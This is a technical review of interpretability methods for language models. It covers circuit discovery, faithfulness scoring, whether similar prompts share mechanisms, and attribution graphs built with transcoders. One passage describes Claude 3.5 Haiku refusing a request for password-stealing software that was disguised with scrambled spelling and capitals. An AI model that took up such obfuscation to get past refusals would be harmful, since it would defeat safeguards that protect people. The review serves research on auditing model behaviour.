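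A low score after removing a circuit could simply mean that the circuit includes parts the model needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed circuits of whole attention heads and MLP layers that they had found for six tasks in five models. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks. The result for heads and layers may not apply to Wu and Barez's circuits, which consist of edges. Removing a circuit found for an unrelated question would show how much of the damage is specific to the original question.

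### The gender-bias experiment

The best evidence that NDF measures something useful comes from an experiment that measured a different outcome, the reduction in gender bias. Wu and Barez took 50 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly favored the stereotypical gender, such as "The doctor said that", where the model predicts "he". They built ten circuits for each prompt and kept the 32 prompts whose best circuit had an NDF above 0.8. They then used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that split activations into features with readable labels, to find gender-related features in the best and worst circuit for each prompt. They set those features to zero and measured how much the bias fell.

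| Circuit | Fall in logit bias | Fall in probability bias |
|---|---|---|
| Best of ten | 0.810 | 0.063 |
| Worst of ten | 0.234 | 0.011 |

Removing the features found with the best circuits clearly reduced bias more than removing those found with other circuits, even per feature removed. But it lowered the average probability bias, initially 0.542, by only about 12%, so most of the bias must depend on something other than these features.

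The experiment compares the two extremes, but selection effects are most worrying among the top few candidates. These prompts also needed little selection. In a second experiment, Wu and Barez used only the circuit from each original prompt, and 27 of the 50 circuits already had an NDF above 0.8. Removing the features found in those 27 circuits reduced the probability bias by 0.066 on average, compared with 0.038 for the other 23. This is evidence for NDF that doesn't depend on selecting among candidates. It is weaker evidence for using NDF on exam questions, where the single-prompt method mostly fails and the result depends heavily on the search.

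### Testing the winner on another counterfactual

Researchers usually guard against selection effects by testing the chosen candidate on data not used to choose it. When the aim is to explain one prompt, the natural held-out data are other counterfactuals for that prompt. A toy model whose output is the sum of the values on three edges, *a*, *b* and *c*, illustrates what they can reveal.

| Prompt | *a* | *b* | *c* | Output |
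|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained prompt | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| First counterfactual | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Second counterfactual | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a candidate circuit contains only edge *a*. With replacement values from the first counterfactual, its output is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, which matches the original output exactly and gives an NDF of 1. But *b* and *c* supplied half of the original output, and leaving them out makes no difference here because the errors in their replacement values cancel. With the second counterfactual, the output is 2 and the NDF falls to 0.5. A search that keeps the best of ten circuits will tend to favor circuits whose errors happen to cancel.

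The held-out counterfactuals should first be of the same kind as the original. For the sarcoidosis question, the researcher could choose the circuit using "Which is the most possible answer?" and then test it with several other questions that contain no medical information. If the score drops sharply, the circuit probably depended on accidental features of the first wording. Geng and colleagues similarly take replacement activations from three different prompts and average the results.

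A different kind of counterfactual tests a broader claim. If the researcher replaces "sarcoidosis" with another disease and keeps the rest of the history, a lower score would suggest that the circuit omits some of the edges through which the disease affects the answer. It wouldn't show that the original selection of edges was lucky, because the new comparison measures a different effect.

A circuit can score well on average over counterfactuals and still fail badly on one of them. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three published circuits, including the one for identifying indirect objects, on the inputs where each diverges most from the full model. A researcher with a query circuit could choose a list of counterfactuals in advance and report the lowest score as well as the average. This would take little extra compute, since each added counterfactual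 requires two runs of the model, one to collect activations and one to test the circuit.

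## Whether similar prompts use the same mechanism

Pooling a prompt with its paraphrases helps explain the model's output on that prompt only if the model processes them all in much the same way. This is true whether the method averages their edge scores or, like Best-of-N sampling, searches them for a good circuit. A faithfulness score can't confirm that the processing is similar, because one circuit can be faithful to prompts that the model handles in unrelated ways.

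### One circuit from two tasks

Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by deliberately mixing two tasks. One was addition, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box, such as medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and must then complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine". They used EAP-IG to find circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each from 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested each circuit on new prompts from both tasks.

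| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each task fails on the other, so the model seems to use different mechanisms for them. Yet the circuit found from the mixture does well on both, and on entity binding it outperforms the circuit found from entity binding alone. The mixture circuit is mostly the two single-task circuits joined together. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Someone who used it to explain the answer to "10 + 50 =" would report a faithfulness of 0.92, even though more than half of the circuit's edges were included because of the entity binding prompts.

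### Variants of one task

Few people would pool addition with boxes by accident, but pooling different versions of one task is standard practice. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: the two above, indirect object identification, and completing a repeated sequence. The variants changed the difficulty, the sentence structure or the vocabulary. The researchers found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. For variants *i* and *j*, the loss from using the wrong circuit is

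$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

where *f* is faithfulness, *C* is a circuit and *D* is a set of test prompts. A circuit failed to transfer if this loss was larger than the chance variation they had estimated with bootstrap samples of the test prompts. Across three models, they made 136 comparisons.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
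| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Sequence completion has no failures, so changing a prompt doesn't always change the mechanism.

The position of an object in a list had a large effect on how well a circuit worked. The researchers listed eight objects and their boxes, then asked about one object. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A person would consider these the same task, and the two prompts can differ by only one letter.

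One-way transfer is harder to interpret. The mechanism for one variant may include the mechanism for the other, or the two may partly overlap. The comparison can also differ between variants. In the standard indirect object task, the counterfactual prompt replaces one name, while in the version with three people it replaces two. A failure to transfer between these versions could therefore come partly from the change in counterfactual. By contrast, the counterfactual in the position variants always replaces the letter of the queried box with one that isn't in the list, so the drop from 0.93 to 0.27 is better evidence of a difference within the model.

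### Grouping prompts by their edge scores

To avoid combining mechanisms, Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which sorts the prompts into groups before looking for circuits. Their version works as follows:

1. Score every edge on every prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total score, and record only which edges are in it.
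3. Compress each record, which may cover a million edges, to 20 numbers that preserve as much of the variation between prompts as possible.
4. Sort the prompts into clusters with similar numbers.
5. Find one circuit for each cluster in the usual way.

When the data mixed different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. Within a task, the method did best on the seven pairs of variants whose circuits transferred in neither direction. All the indirect object prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, whereas 50% would be expected from random groups.

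The circuits from these clusters gave less clear results. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker version of this pattern. Random groups showed this kind of split in two of the seven. For pairs that transferred one way or both ways, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. The researchers also gave the algorithm the number of clusters, which someone with an unfamiliar set of prompts wouldn't know. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, which seems right.

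### Tracing each prompt from a single run

The edge scores in this method still depend on a counterfactual for every prompt. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) use no counterfactuals in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, an earlier version of their paper on clusters of circuits. Their method, ACC++, traces why each attention head attended where it did, using only the model's ordinary run on the explained prompt.

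An attention head compares the token position that receives information, *d*, with each position it could take information from, *s*. Apart from scaling and some details that vary between models, the score for a pair of positions is

$$A'_{ds} = x_d^{\top}\, \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_d \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

Here *x* is the residual stream at a position, and Ω is a matrix of fixed weights belonging to the head. The sum on the right splits Ω into separate channels, where *u*ₖ and *v*ₖ are the directions that channel *k* reads and σₖ is its strength. The residual stream is itself a sum of the outputs of earlier components. The researchers can therefore measure what each earlier component contributed through each channel, which they call a signal. To build a circuit from these signals, they:

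1. start with the components that directly affect the logit of the answer;
2. take an attention head in the circuit and a pair of positions it connects, and use integrated gradients to estimate how much each signal contributed to the attention between them;
3. remove the strongest signals one after another until the attention falls below a threshold;
4. add the removed signals to the circuit as edges, then repeat the procedure for the heads that produced them, back to the input.

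This takes one forward pass and no counterfactual prompt, but step 3 still compares the actual attention with what it would be without a signal, which amounts to replacing that signal with zero. The choice of threshold also affects which edges enter the circuit.

Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 indirect object prompts, with 15 wordings, two name orders and 100 examples of each combination. They traced a circuit for every prompt that each model answered correctly and clustered the circuits by overlap. The clusters were sharpest when two edges counted as the same only if their channels also matched. The circuits split by name order and wording in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, but followed neither closely in the larger Gemma-2 2B, where two prompts with the same template had circuits almost as different as those of two prompts chosen at random.

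For each cluster, the researchers chose the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others as its representative. In GPT-2, the representatives for the two name orders contain the same Name Mover Head (head 9 of layer 9, counting both from zero), which copies the correct name to the output. But this head receives very different signals in the two circuits, a difference that a list of heads would have missed. When the correct name comes second ("Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to"), four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automated labeling system described as "second item in parallel pair". When the correct name comes first, this label wouldn't fit, and the Name Mover Head relies on more general signals about repeated structure.

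Some of the labels may be inaccurate. A language model wrote each label from examples of text on which the signal was strong, and the system then tested the label on other examples. In GPT-2, 63% of signals had a label that passed this test, but in Gemma only 31% did. The researchers measured the difference between the signals directly, though, so it doesn't depend on the labels.

### Sentence patterns with separate circuits

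Wu and colleagues found an even sharper split in subject-verb agreement. They took 1,000 prompts in different sentence patterns, found a circuit for each prompt, and computed the overlap between every pair of circuits. For scoring, they used a variant of EAP-IG that weights the slope at each step by how far the activation moved in that step. They chose a circuit size at which the average unfaithfulness was below 0.2. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Sentence patterns also affected the circuits for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, and the same was true in Pythia-160M.

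They then used the circuit from one prompt on another. The first prompt was "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the second was "The teachers the parent", which should continue with a singular verb. The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.126, so they shared about 164 edges. The scores below are the probability of verbs with the right grammatical number minus that of verbs with the wrong number.

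| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

Wu and colleagues' figures don't quite establish their conclusion that the senators circuit pushes the model in the wrong direction on the teachers prompt. All the edges outside the circuit carry activations from the counterfactual prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb, so even an empty circuit would favor the wrong verb. Telling whether the circuit reverses the model's preference or simply fails to transfer would require the model's score on the counterfactual prompt, which the comparison leaves out.

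The two prompts also differ in which word the counterfactual changes. In ten of the study's fifteen sentence patterns, the verb has to agree with the first noun, and the counterfactual changes that noun. In the other five, the verb has to agree with the last noun, and the counterfactual changes that one instead. Because the sentence pattern and the comparison vary together, the split into two groups could reflect both.

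Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because any task can be written in countless ways. They also tested whether sparse models, trained so that most of their weights are zero, reuse one circuit for many patterns. In a Python task, predicting which quotation mark closes a string, the overlap between circuits for different patterns was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a dense model with similar overall performance, so sparsity didn't merge the circuits. Making the models sparser did raise the overlap between patterns, but it also raised the overlap between unrelated tasks.

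Two circuits of equal size with an overlap index of 0.31 share 47% of their edges. An index of 0.31 is well above the value of about 0.03 expected for two random circuits of the size used here, about 5% of the model.

### Different circuits with the same function

Edge overlap can also exaggerate the differences, as it did when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a model on copying common and rare words. Each prompt had five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model had to produce the sixth. The researchers sorted words into four groups by frequency in the training data and added a fifth, mixed group. They searched for circuits three times in each group, with new prompts each time, using ACDC, a method that removes an edge if doing so barely changes the output.

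The circuits differed a great deal, but mostly by chance. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.385 between circuits from repeated searches with the same frequency group and 0.366 between circuits from searches with different groups. Across the five Pythia models, circuits were only two to three percentage points more accurate on the group used to find them than on the others.

The researchers also measured how much the edges specific to one group help the other groups. They began with a core of edges that the search had selected for all five groups, then added the edges specific to one group. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that group and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.010. The gain of 0.756 equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, so the added edges probably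 include some that several groups share, which would make the test less strict than it sounds.

In a third test, the researchers swapped activations instead of circuits, replacing the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another frequency group. In every model except the smallest, the output then matched the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. This shows that these models represent the answer in the same form for common and rare words. It is weaker evidence about how they found the answer, because the swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the residual stream may already contain the finished answer.

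To check that these tests do not always find a single mechanism, the researchers trained small models in which a cue at the start of the prompt determined whether to copy a word or recall a memorized one. They confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated searches with one rule, and edges from one rule's circuit did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this clearly separated.

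Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement and again found that 94% to 99% of the benefit carried over between frequency groups. This is compatible with the almost separate circuits that Wu and colleagues found for the same task, because changing the sentence pattern can change which noun the verb has to agree with, while replacing a common noun with a rare one doesn't affect the grammar.

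### Where the criteria disagree

The four studies use different tests to decide whether two prompts involve different mechanisms.

| Study | What differs between prompts | Evidence of a different mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Rai and colleagues | difficulty, structure or vocabulary | faithfulness drops when the circuits are exchanged |
| Franco and colleagues | name order and wording | circuits share few edges and signals |
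| Wu and colleagues | sentence pattern | circuits share few edges; one pair also fails an exchange |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | word frequency | exchanging circuits or activations changes the result |

Suppose two edges carry the same name to the output and either one is enough. A search might keep the first edge for one prompt and the second for another. The circuits then don't overlap, but they transfer perfectly. Now suppose the model has only one such edge, which carries "the second name" on one prompt and "the name that occurs once" on the other. The circuits are identical and transfer perfectly, yet the model identified the name in different ways.

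Real circuits show the first kind of disagreement. In the 136 pairs of variants, the median overlap was 0.54 when circuits transferred both ways, 0.55 when they transferred one way and 0.45 when they transferred neither way, so overlap couldn't distinguish two-way from one-way transfer. In Qwen, the circuits for the first and eighth objects overlap by 0.41, yet the first object's circuit fails on the eighth object's prompts. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different word frequencies overlap less (about 0.37) but mostly transfer well. The models and circuit sizes differ, but no single overlap cutoff would correctly predict transfer in both cases.

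The signals in GPT-2's Name Mover Head are an example of the second kind. In a later version of their work, Franco and colleagues report something similar for indirect object prompts in four languages, where the model reuses components but the signals are often specific to the language. In Pythia-160M, by contrast, the clusters look less important when the signals are compared, because representative circuits for two wordings, "working at the" and "commuting to the", mostly contain the same heads with matching signals. Franco and colleagues did not exchange circuits between clusters, so it is unclear how many clusters would pass a transfer test.

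Transfer also has weaknesses as a criterion. A circuit that combines two mechanisms will pass on prompts that use either one, as the mixed circuit for addition and boxes did. Circuit size also affects transfer. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were right on 92.1% of prompts with common words, but circuits found with common words were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer ones. By the standard of Rai and colleagues, this would probably count as one-way transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. Size can't explain the 86 one-way pairs, because those circuits were all the same size.

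The result also depends on which edges the test keeps. A strict test keeps only the circuit's selected edges, while a looser one keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. In Pythia-1.4B, the looser test raised the accuracy of the shared core by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a poor circuit can seem to transfer under the looser test because it keeps so many extra edges.

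The replacement value can also affect the conclusion. Circuits for the copying task had a small but statistically significant advantage on their own frequency group when the replacement activations came from counterfactual prompts. The advantage was not significant when the replacements were zeros or means. However, using zeros reduced the accuracy of the three largest models to almost nothing, which left little room for an advantage to appear.

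### Choosing paraphrases for one odd prompt

People usually choose paraphrases by meaning, but there is no general rule for which rewordings leave the mechanism unchanged. Name order mattered most in GPT-2, wording in Pythia and position in Qwen, while neither name order nor wording explained much in Gemma. In the sarcoidosis question, moving the disease from the first sentence to the last could change the circuit even though the medical facts would stay the same, just as asking about a different position in the list of boxes changed the circuit for that task.

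Pooling is riskier when the output is unusual. Suppose a model gives a suspicious answer to one prompt and ordinary answers to nine paraphrases. The cause of the suspicious answer probably depends on something the paraphrases changed. If the responsible edge scores 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the paraphrases, its average is 0.1, so it ranks below an edge that scores 0.2 on all ten. The pooled circuit would then mainly explain the ordinary answers. Best-of-N sampling avoids the averaging, but nine of its ten candidates would come from prompts on which the responsible edge scores 0.

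Clustering is unlikely to solve this. The algorithm that Rai and colleagues use puts every prompt in some cluster, so a single unusual prompt will often end up in the nearest large one. Most of the existing evidence also comes from prompts where the model behaves as expected. Franco and colleagues traced only correct answers, and Rai and colleagues left out tasks that a model usually got wrong. Prompts with odd outputs could vary more in mechanism than these studies suggest.

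An investigator can start by checking which paraphrases reproduce the odd output. Those that do are candidates for pooling, but different mechanisms can produce the same output. The investigator should therefore find a circuit for each paraphrase, then test it on the original prompt and test the original prompt's circuit on the paraphrase. Each test should keep only the selected edges and use the same kind of counterfactual. Rai and colleagues could estimate chance variation from many test prompts, which isn't possible with only one, but repeating the tests with several similar counterfactuals would give at least a rough idea of the noise.

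Paraphrases that don't reproduce the output shouldn't go into the pool, but they make good counterfactual prompts. If one differs from the original by only a few words and has the same number of tokens, patching between the two can show where the model's processing of those words changes the answer. This comparison addresses why the model gave the odd answer to this wording and an ordinary answer to another. That may be closer to what the investigator wants to know than anything a pooled circuit could show.

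## Attribution graphs, which use no explicit counterfactual prompt

An attribution graph can be computed from a single run of the model on the explained prompt, without a counterfactual prompt or replacement activations. This helps when an investigator has one odd output and no idea what to compare it with. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which was developed at the AI company Anthropic. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's production models. Unlike a query circuit, an attribution graph describes an interpretable stand-in for the model rather than the model itself.

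### Building the graph

Single neurons in an MLP layer are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to many unrelated things. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. It has a very large number of features, but only a few are active at a time. Many of its features respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital". Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Its training penalizes both prediction errors and active features.

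Their largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a research model with 18 layers, the figures were 10 million, 88 and 11.5%. When the transcoder simply took the place of the research model's MLP layers, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore adjust the stand-in to each prompt they want to explain:

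1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record the MLP outputs, the attention patterns (how much each head takes from each position) and the factors that normalize the residual stream.
2. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder, and add whatever it missed as constants. These constants appear in the graph as error nodes.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their recorded values.
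4. Calculate how much each active feature, input token and error node contributes directly to each later feature and to the output.

The first three steps produce the local replacement model. Its output matches the original model's exactly, but only on this prompt, because the error terms are specific to the prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

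With attention and normalization frozen, the only operations between one feature and the next are additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. The contribution of a source *s* to a target *t* is therefore

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a*ₛ is the source's activation on this prompt and *w* is the amount that each unit of activation adds to the target's input. The contributions to a feature, plus a constant, add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if this total passes a threshold. Effects that run through other features appear as paths of several edges.

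For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues computed, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features combine with features for "capital" to activate features that promote the word "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin".

### Pruning and the choice of output

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output. The following simplified graph, with invented numbers, shows how they calculate influence.

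| Target | Contributions |
|---|---|
| "Austin" logit | 3 from the "say Austin" feature, 1 from the Texas feature |
| "say Austin" feature | 2 from the Texas feature, 2 from the word "capital" |
| Texas feature | 3 from the word "Dallas", 1 from an error node |

The method first converts the contributions to each target into shares. The Texas feature supplies 0.25 of the logit's input directly. "Say Austin" supplies the other 0.75 and gets half of its own input from the Texas feature, so the Texas feature's total influence is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. The word "Dallas" supplies three quarters of that, or 0.47, and the error node supplies 0.16. The replacement score, which is the share of influence that comes from input tokens rather than error nodes, is 0.84. Because the calculation ignores signs, a feature that works against the answer can rank as high as one that supports it.

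By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. They call their thresholds arbitrary. For one prompt, raising the cutoff from 80% to 95% enlarged the graph from 55 to 236 nodes. After this pruning, they group features with similar roles by hand.

Researchers also have to choose which output to trace. Suppose a "say a capital" feature adds 4 to both the "Austin" and "Sacramento" logits, while the Texas feature adds 3 to "Austin" alone. The "say a capital" feature contributes more than the Texas feature to the "Austin" logit, but it contributes nothing to the difference between the two logits, while the Texas feature contributes 3. Ameisen and colleagues usually trace the most likely next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, whereas Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, trace a single token.

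### The case for an explanation without a neighborhood

Of the methods covered so far, attribution graphs come closest to explaining an output without a comparison. The transcoder, the prompt and the target determine the full graph, so there are no paraphrases or noise to choose. Computing the graph never puts the model into an artificial state, whereas patching often does. The graph can also include features that a counterfactual prompt would hide, such as a feature for English in the Colosseum example.

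Zero is also a more natural reference for a transcoder feature than for an attention head, because a transcoder feature is inactive on most text, while a head always produces some output. Part of each edge doesn't depend on the prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) separates circuits into terms that depend on the input and terms that don't, which lets researchers look for the same connection on other prompts.

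Another advantage is that the investigator doesn't need a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break before the second line, though the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only on reaching the last word. Changing those features altered the final word. A researcher who had to write a counterfactual prompt first might never have looked at the line break.

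### Where comparisons return

The edge formula still compares the source's activation with zero. The product *a*ₛ*w* is how much the target's input would fall if the source became inactive and everything else in the formula stayed fixed. In input attribution terms, this is gradient times input with a baseline of zero.

That baseline suits some questions better than others. When Haiku completes "36+59=", many active features represent only that the prompt is about arithmetic or that a number should come next. Their effects are large relative to a baseline where they are inactive, but they don't explain why the answer is 95 rather than 94. Lindsey and colleagues call such parts of a graph "boring" and mostly leave them out of their diagrams. Ameisen and colleagues suggest removing features that are active on every prompt in a family, which requires choosing the family.

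Freezing attention has a larger effect. Suppose an attention head's output is the product of how strongly it attends to a word and the information it copies from that word, and both equal 1. The graph holds the attention at 1 and compares the information with zero. This is the same as explaining *x*₁*x*₂ with the baseline (1, 0), which gave all the credit to *x*₂. The graph therefore gives no credit to whatever caused the head to attend to that word.

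Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this makes their graphs "essentially useless". One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it follows "Aunt". Another prompt asks when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph attributes the answer "B" to a feature that is active after the letter B, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A graph for the sarcoidosis question could fail in the same way, by tracing the answer "A" to the option label "A" without showing how the model chose the diagnosis.

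*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns. A head's score for a pair of positions depends on the activations at both, so the method attributes the score to pairs of features, one from each position. With 235 active features at each position, there are about 55,000 pairs. Explaining attention also involves comparison, because a head divides a fixed total of attention among the positions. Raising every score equally changes nothing, so explaining why the head attended to one word means explaining why it didn't attend to the others. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) builds a contrast into its method for finding what makes a head attend to a token.

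The transcoder's training data also affects what can appear in a graph. In one test, Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They attribute this to the request being so unlike typical prompts. Investigators most need graphs for suspicious outputs, but the prompts that lead to those outputs may often be unusual too, so their graphs are likely to be the least complete.

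Friedman and Song found a similar loss of fit when they changed the model instead of the prompt. They edited the weights of Gemma-2-2B to change single facts, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and kept the transcoder trained on the original model. The median replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact and hardly changed on prompts about related facts. Someone who audits a fine-tuned model with a transcoder trained on an earlier version should therefore check the score on the prompt being explained, because the average score could be high even if the fit on that prompt is poor.

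### Right outputs by the wrong mechanism

Error nodes show where the transcoder's predictions fall short. They can't show whether an accurate prediction came from the right computation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a short note that he describes as very preliminary, demonstrates the problem with a model that returns the absolute value of each number in a list. The correct mechanism handles every number separately:

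$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on random lists learns this solution. Olah then made one list, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra feature that recognizes *p* as a whole and outputs *p*:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

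With λ = 1 and *b* = 2, the feature's activation on *p* is 3 − 2 = 1, so it correctly outputs (1, 1, 1, 0, …). If the first number drops to 0.5, the real model lowers only the first output, to 0.5. The extra feature, taken alone, lowers all three, because its activation falls to 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.

An attribution graph for *p* based on this feature would have no error, yet it would wrongly show each of the three outputs depending on all three inputs. The sparsity penalty encourages this because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than three. In Olah's experiments, the problem grew with the strength of the penalty and the amount of repetition.

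Olah tried to fix this by also training the transcoder to match the model's slopes, meaning how each output responds to a small change in each input. This largely removed the memorizing feature. In effect, the transcoder must match the model on inputs very close to each training input as well as on the input itself, so the fix reintroduces a comparison with nearby inputs. Olah doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, where neurons that serve several features blur the slopes.

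Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a two-layer network that checks whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. Its first layer makes the two comparisons, and its second layer combines them. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features, because its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly. In the real network, the answer depends on the intermediate results, so cutting the connection between the layers breaks the computation.

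The design favors this shortcut because having an active feature write to another layer adds little to the penalty, while activating a new feature in that layer adds more. A per-layer transcoder, whose features write only to their own layer, used the second layer correctly. But per-layer transcoders have a different problem, because they represent a concept that persists across layers as a long chain of near-identical features.

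The choice between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders can change the explanation of a single output. Lange and colleagues examined how Gemma-2-2B produces the word "sell" while reciting the MIT license, a standard software license. The per-layer graph showed general grammar features for lists of present-tense verbs combining with features for words about selling. The cross-layer graph suggested that the model had simply memorized the text. Weakening the grammar features made the model write "selling" instead, and had similar effects on an invented license, so these features do affect the output. The researchers still can't rule out that the cross-layer graph is right, because nobody knows the true mechanism. An investigator who used only one transcoder would not have seen the disagreement.

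### Testing graphs in the original model

Because a graph describes the stand-in model, Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento". They had found the California features by running a second prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", so this test needed a counterfactual prompt even though building the graph didn't.

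Ameisen and colleagues also measured the fit more systematically by removing each feature in turn on 20 prompts and recording the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72. They then made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in activation pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the errors compounded over further layers. Claims about a long chain of steps are therefore less secure than claims about neighboring steps.

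Some agreement between the graph and these tests is guaranteed. If feature A feeds directly into feature B, suppressing A lowers B's input almost automatically, because the experiment uses the same fixed connections as the graph. The test is informative because it shows whether the change also reaches a third feature and the output. The researchers also keep attention patterns fixed during these experiments, so a successful test is not evidence that freezing them was safe.

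The researchers must also choose how strongly to change a feature. Setting it to zero would match the comparison that defines its edges, but this often has too little effect on the output, so they set features to negative multiples of their original values. They call this choice "somewhat ad-hoc". In an example where the model completes an acronym, setting the "say _A" feature to −1 times its original value barely affected the answer, while setting it to −5 times had a larger effect. Moving from 1 to −5 is six times the change of moving from 1 to 0. A test at −5 can show that the feature is able to affect the output, but it doesn't measure how much the feature contributed on the original run.

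They usually also choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. Friedman and Song compare two ways to select features, and they also report each set's result at the strength and layer range that worked best. Across 24 edits, features selected by comparing graphs before and after the edit raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, against 5.90 for an equal number selected by influence alone. The two selections suppressed the old answer about equally well. An auditor who reports such a test should give results for several strengths, including zero, and compare them with the results of equally large changes to other features.

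In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built attribution graphs for an image generator and changed features chosen from the graphs. To guard against another source of bias, they had people label the resulting images without knowing which ones came from an intervention. Changing features chosen from a graph corrected a color bias more often than changing the target feature alone, and it destroyed the pictured object less often than changing features chosen because they tended to be active together. This shows that the graphs help people find useful interventions, though an intervention can be useful even if some edges in the graph are wrong.

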